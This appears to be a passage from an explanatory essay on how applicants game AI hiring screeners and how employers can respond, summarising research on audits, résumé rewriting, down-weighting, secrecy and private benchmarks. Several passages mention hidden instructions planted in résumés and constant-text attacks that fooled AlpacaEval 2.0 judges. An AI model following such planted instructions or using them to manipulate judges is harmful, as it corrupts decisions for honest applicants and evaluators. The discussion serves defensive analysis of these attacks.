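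The recall of Zhang and colleagues' detectors on hidden text could be anywhere from under a third to nearly 100%, so they might reach any of these rates. A harsher penalty also does more harm when the detector is wrong. An honest applicant whose watermark was mistaken for hidden text would lose her chance at eleven vacancies instead of one.

### Checking claims

The detectors cannot find a lie told in plain view, but the employer can check whether a claim is true. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies an institution that accepts everyone whose reported features pass a threshold and can audit some of the reports. For someone who would fail by telling the truth and pass by lying, the incentive to lie is

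1 − (1 + c) × the chance of an audit

Acceptance is worth 1, and an audit takes it away from a liar and adds a fine of c. Lying has no expected gain once the chance of an audit reaches 1/(1 + c). With no fine, the institution has to audit everyone. It has to audit half if the fine equals the value of acceptance, and one in ten if the fine is nine times that value.

With a limited budget for checks, gaming becomes harder to deter as applications increase. Suppose the hospital can check 20 people. If 100 applicants pass its screener, each has a 20% chance of being checked, and the fine has to be four times the value of the job. If chatbots help 400 applicants pass, the chance drops to 5% and the fine has to be 19 times the value. The hospital can't fine anyone, and a ban is rarely as bad for an applicant as a fine that large.

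An employer can avoid the problem by verifying the claims of everyone it is about to hire. A false claim about knowing Python can then win Dana an interview but not the job. This takes little work because few applicants get that far, but it doesn't help the honest applicant who lost the interview to Dana.

A work sample tests the ability directly. The hospital could give Dana an hour and a practice database and ask her to answer some questions with SQL. It would have to supervise her, since at home she could have a chatbot do the exercise. Ordinary code could mark most of the work by running her queries and comparing the results with the correct ones, so she would have little opportunity to influence a language model judge through what she writes.

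### Two tickets for every applicant

Penalties and checks don't deter restyling, because a polished résumé contains nothing to detect or disprove. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes polishing every applicant's résumé. The employer rewrites each one with its own language model, scores both the submitted version and the rewrite, and counts the higher score.

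The researchers found that some models improve a résumé's score much more than others. GPT-4o raised the scores of 75% of 520 résumés, while the cheaper Mixtral raised the scores of about half. A second rewrite changed a résumé much less than the first.

In their theory, a résumé has factual features, such as years of experience, and style features, such as vocabulary. A rewrite leaves the facts alone and replaces the style with a random draw that depends only on the model. If an applicant's original résumé would fail, the chance of passing is

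1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

where a is the chance that the applicant's own rewrite passes and h is the chance that the employer's does. Suppose two equally qualified people have original résumés that would fail. One uses a strong chatbot and has a 60% chance of passing, and the other uses a weak one and has a 20% chance. If the employer's rewrite has a 60% chance, theirs rise to 84% and 68%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 16, because the extra draw matters only to people who would otherwise have failed. The strong chatbot is now worth less, so applicants have less reason to pay for it.

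Cohen and colleagues prove that under ordinary screening, an applicant with a better model is at least as likely to pass as one with the same résumé and a worse model. If the employer's cutoff stays the same, a second ticket never widens the gap between their chances and never lowers the chances of qualified people in either group. The cutoff can stay the same if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use. The gap shrinks exponentially towards zero as the employer adds tickets from a model at least as good as the applicants' best. In the example, each further ticket multiplies the gap by 0.4.

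These results assume a cutoff so high that no rewrite ever gets an unqualified applicant through. If each rewrite gives an unqualified applicant even a 5% chance of passing, twenty rewrites raise that chance to 64%. Allowing extra rewrites is therefore safe only if style alone cannot get an unqualified applicant past the judge.

The researchers simulated the scheme on the 520 résumés, half from designers and half from project managers, with one advertisement for each job. A résumé counted as qualified if it came from the matching occupation. The employer and a random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, while the other applicants had something weaker.

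| Job | Weaker group's tool | Qualified applicants accepted, one ticket | Two tickets | Gap between groups, one ticket | Two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Designer | GPT-4o mini | 33% | 36% | 0 points | −1 point |
| Manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
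| Manager | GPT-4o mini | 12% | 13% | 4 points | 3 points |

The scheme helped most when the weaker group had no chatbot. When that group used GPT-4o mini, which was free at the time, there was little or no gap to close. The screener was also very strict, and even with two tickets it rejected 62% of the qualified designers in the best case. It was an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in the job advertisement, so the simulation doesn't show how a language model judge would respond.

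The second draw is probably less independent than the theory assumes, since rewriting a polished résumé changes it little. In the extreme case, the employer's rewrite would not help the person with the strong chatbot, who would stay at 60% while the other person rose to 68%.

The scheme also assumes that rewriting leaves the facts unchanged. The researchers told the models to add nothing and found no invented facts in the samples they inspected. But in Xu and colleagues' study, polishing slightly changed some applicants' claims. If the hospital's own model did the same, the hospital would credit Dana with something she never claimed. Also, because the submitted version still counts, an applicant whose hidden instruction earns a high score keeps that score.

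### Relying less on what is easy to change

An employer could instead give less weight to the parts of an application that are easiest to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. An institution observes a person's action x and responds with Y = βx + β₀, where β is the weight it gives to x. The person's action is

x = η + mβγ

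Here η is the person's natural action, which the institution wants to know, γ is their gaming ability, and m measures how easy x is to manipulate. A larger β gives people more reason to game, which makes x less informative.

Suppose natural action and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and m is 1. The table shows the average squared error for each weight, where ignoring x gives an error of 1. The last column shows the weight a statistician would recommend after studying the data people produce in response to each weight.

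| Weight in use | Error | Weight the new data recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An institution that learns from data collected before anyone had a reason to game will choose a weight of 1. People then game so much that the institution does no better than if it had ignored x. If it keeps refitting its rule to new data, it settles at 0.68, where refitting returns the weight already in use. A weight of 0.59 is better because the reduction in gaming is worth more than the information the institution loses. Frankel and Kartik prove that in their model the best weight is always closer to zero than the weight at which refitting settles.

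The institution has to commit itself to the lower weight. While it uses 0.59, 0.74 will look like the best weight in its own data, and an analyst who forgets why the weight is low will raise it and bring the gaming back. Competition adds to the temptation, because a single bank that discounts credit scores is at a disadvantage to banks that use them fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that a government might have to intervene.

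Discounting a signal also doesn't make an employer's judgments more accurate if the signal still separates better candidates from worse ones, as it does in Spence's theory.

The hospital could give the cover letter less weight and a supervised test more, but only if it scores them separately, as UNU's prototype does when it applies weights in code. A judge that reads the whole application and gives one verdict has no β to adjust, and prompting it to give style less weight may or may not work.

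### Making improvement the best response

Even if all these rules worked, Dana could still have no reason to learn Python. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a rule can make honest effort the best choice even though gaming is easier.

In their main example, a student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. Suppose points rise in proportion to effort. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. Cheating or copying raises a single mark faster than studying does, but matching an hour of studying on both marks takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating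 or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points, so the student cheats.

The teacher can find weights that make studying the best choice whenever

(study ÷ cheating, on the test) + (study ÷ copying, on the homework) ≥ 1

where each term compares the points gained per hour. In the example the sum is 4/3. If studying added only 1 point to each mark, it would be 2/3, and no weights would work. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a similar condition for any number of activities and measures. They also show that complicated formulas add nothing. If any rule that never penalises a higher mark can produce the desired effort, some weighted sum can too.

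This is a problem for a screener that reads only text. Learning Python would take Dana a hundred hours and improve her résumé, letter and written answers, but she could improve all three in minutes by lying. If the screener asked for a fourth document, lying in that too would take her only a few more minutes. A supervised test would help because lying would not raise her score.

An employer also has to know what makes people better at the job. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement produced by a rule f as the average change in people's true quality Y once they have responded to it:

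I(f) = E[Y after responding to f] − E[Y]

Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule produces improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but it produces only extra contributions if better engineers simply contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that a method for designing rules that produce improvement could also be used to work out which features cause which, so designing such rules is at least as hard as discovering causes. Common sense is a poor substitute for discovering causes. They note that the evidence suggests rewarding punctuality does not raise productivity, although it sounds as if it would.

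A rule can lead people to improve even if it rewards something that has no effect on quality. A test score does not make Dana a better analyst, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the score, she will study and become more skilled. The employer therefore needs to know what causes skill and how hard each way of raising the score is for her.

### Raising the bar to encourage effort

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who choose between gaming, improving and doing nothing. Gaming and improving both raise a person's score by a random amount, but improving tends to raise it further and has a higher cost. Each person picks the action that adds most to their chance of acceptance after subtracting its cost.

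Suppose gaming costs a tenth of the prize and adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Improving costs three-tenths of the prize and adds between 0 and 20. For someone d points short of the cutoff, the net benefits are:

Gaming: 0.9 − d/10

Improving: 0.7 − d/20

People less than 4 points short of the cutoff do better by gaming, and people 4 to 14 points short do better by improving. Anyone further away does nothing. If the institution raises its cutoff by 5 points, someone who was 2 points short and would have gamed is now 7 points short and studies instead, but someone who was 12 points short and would have studied is now 17 points short and gives up.

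Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that an institution that anticipates these responses chooses a stricter cutoff, which pushes unqualified people towards improvement. They also find that a fairness rule that equalises decisions between groups can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the institution doesn't anticipate how people will respond. An institution that does can meet the same rule and keep the incentive. The numerical evidence comes from simulated people based on statistics about real American credit scores.

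In earlier models, a higher cutoff was a burden on qualified people, but in this one it has a benefit. The benefit depends on improving getting people further than gaming does. That assumption is reasonable for exams, but with instruction injection, gaming may get people further. If adding a hidden sentence takes almost no effort and can lift any résumé to the top, nobody has a reason to improve, whatever the cutoff.

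### Keeping the rule secret

Many institutions rely on secrecy instead. Apart from the risk of leaks, Kleinberg and Raghavan object that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. It can also make decisions less accurate. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error when people respond to a guess − error when people respond to the true rule

They prove that secrecy increases the error rate whenever it changes the verdict on more than twice as many people as the open rule misjudges. Suppose an open rule would misjudge 5% of people, and secrecy changes 20% of the verdicts. At most 5 percentage points of those changes can be corrections, so at least 15 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 10 points.

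In a simulation with 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, applicants had to guess a hidden rule from a sample of earlier decisions. When the samples were small, hiding the rule raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed an open rule failed. When each applicant saw 4,096 examples, the increase was still about 4 points.

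The simulation also used the real social network among Prosper's members. One borrower would have been approved on her true record, but she learned from contacts who had all been refused except one. She drew the wrong conclusion, changed her application, and was refused.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of past rules because they can't see the current one. Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case limit on the institution's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weights in that average. When γ is 0.9, this is a factor of ten.

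None of this shows that openness is always better, and Ghalme and colleagues found some cases in which secrecy reduced errors.

An institution can also reveal only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this lets the institution judge everyone correctly. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people who score 1.9 or above are qualified, and raising a score by one unit takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. If the whole rule is public, the best cutoff is 2. Everyone who scores 1 or above raises their score to 2 and passes, so the institution is right about only 55% of people.

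Now suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. The institution keeps its cutoff at 2 but says only that it is one of the two. Hardly anyone below 1.9 goes all the way to 2, because the last stretch takes more effort than the extra 10% chance of passing is worth. People at 1.9 or above are close enough to go to 2 and make sure they pass. They all pass and everyone else fails, so the institution is right every time.

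The institution has said nothing false, but its approach depends on people holding a mostly wrong belief. People with scores between 0.9 and 1.8, who make up 45% of the population, raise their scores to 1.8 and get nothing for it. The trick would also stop working once people compared results. Finding the best partial disclosure is NP-hard when people's beliefs can take any form, though the paper gives efficient solutions for some simple beliefs.

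### What an employer owes applicants

Ghalme and colleagues mention the public debate over whether people have a legal or ethical right to understand the reasoning behind algorithmic decisions. Total secrecy would conflict with such a right, and misleading applicants to improve accuracy is hard to reconcile with it.

The conflict is smaller if the hospital decides separately how much to disclose about its criteria and its software. Telling Dana that she was rejected because the job requires Python gives her a reason to learn it or to lie about knowing it, so the hospital should be most open about the criteria it verifies. She doesn't need the wording of the prompt or the name of the model to understand the decision, and those details would mostly help someone attack the judge. Keeping them secret is reasonable but weak protection, since applicants who hide a command in a résumé rarely know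 either.

### Private benchmarks

The case for secrecy is stronger for benchmarks. A developer that knows which tasks a benchmark contains has a reason to train for those tasks and neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome, because the set could always omit an important task, which the developer would then have no reason to work on.

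If the evaluator instead draws a hidden task at random, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might appear. This can include tasks that the evaluator has never heard of, if the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. The loss to society is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

where μ is how much each task really matters, π is the developer's belief about which tasks will appear, and TV is the distance between those distributions. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task. If the developer's beliefs match what matters, the loss is zero.

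A benchmark with one task gives a very noisy score, so the evaluator will want to use more. But each round shows the developer what kinds of task to expect. With k tasks per round, t rounds and N possible tasks, the limit on the loss rises to

4B × kt / (kt + N)

If there are 400 possible tasks and the evaluator uses ten per round, the limit reaches a fifth of its maximum after ten rounds and half after forty. With one task per round, the limit reaches only 2% of its maximum after ten rounds, but the score has about ten times the variance. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can counter the leak by continually finding gaps in what its tasks cover and adding tasks to fill them.

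A simulation tested the effect of adding new kinds of task, using 48 AI systems' results on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. The loss grew over 200 rounds when no new kinds were added, but rose at first and then fell when they were. Real evaluators may struggle to add tasks quickly enough. HELM, a well-known benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to audit.

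Hiding the tasks doesn't protect the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, attackers beat real models by submitting the same text for every question, though they had never seen the test questions. An evaluator with private tasks still needs a judge that resists manipulation, or tasks that code can grade.

### Experiments with real people

Researchers have tested only a few of these ideas on people with something to gain. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where many lenders judge borrowers by how they use their phones. They built an app that imitated these lenders by basing cash payments on each person's phone use. They estimated how hard it was for people to change their behaviour, built decision rules that took this difficulty into account, and compared them with ordinary rules. Frankel and Kartik cite the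 experiment as a demonstration of the method's value.

This study is the closest test of down-weighting on real behaviour, and the researchers published their plan in advance. But they could break phone use down into behaviours they could count, and estimate how hard each one was to change. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model might respond to in a résumé.

A much larger experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, did not test gaming. Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi randomly assigned 70,000 real applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Applicants tend to choose the interviewer they expect to do better with, so an employer can learn something about them from their choice.

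The researchers used the results to model what happens when employers act on that information. If employers use it without applicants' knowledge, they hire more accurately, and less able applicants lose. If everyone knows, employers and the most able applicants gain slightly, but less able applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. These effects come from the model, not from observing employers who used such rules. They do suggest that an employer should ask who loses from a more accurate rule, even when nobody cheats.
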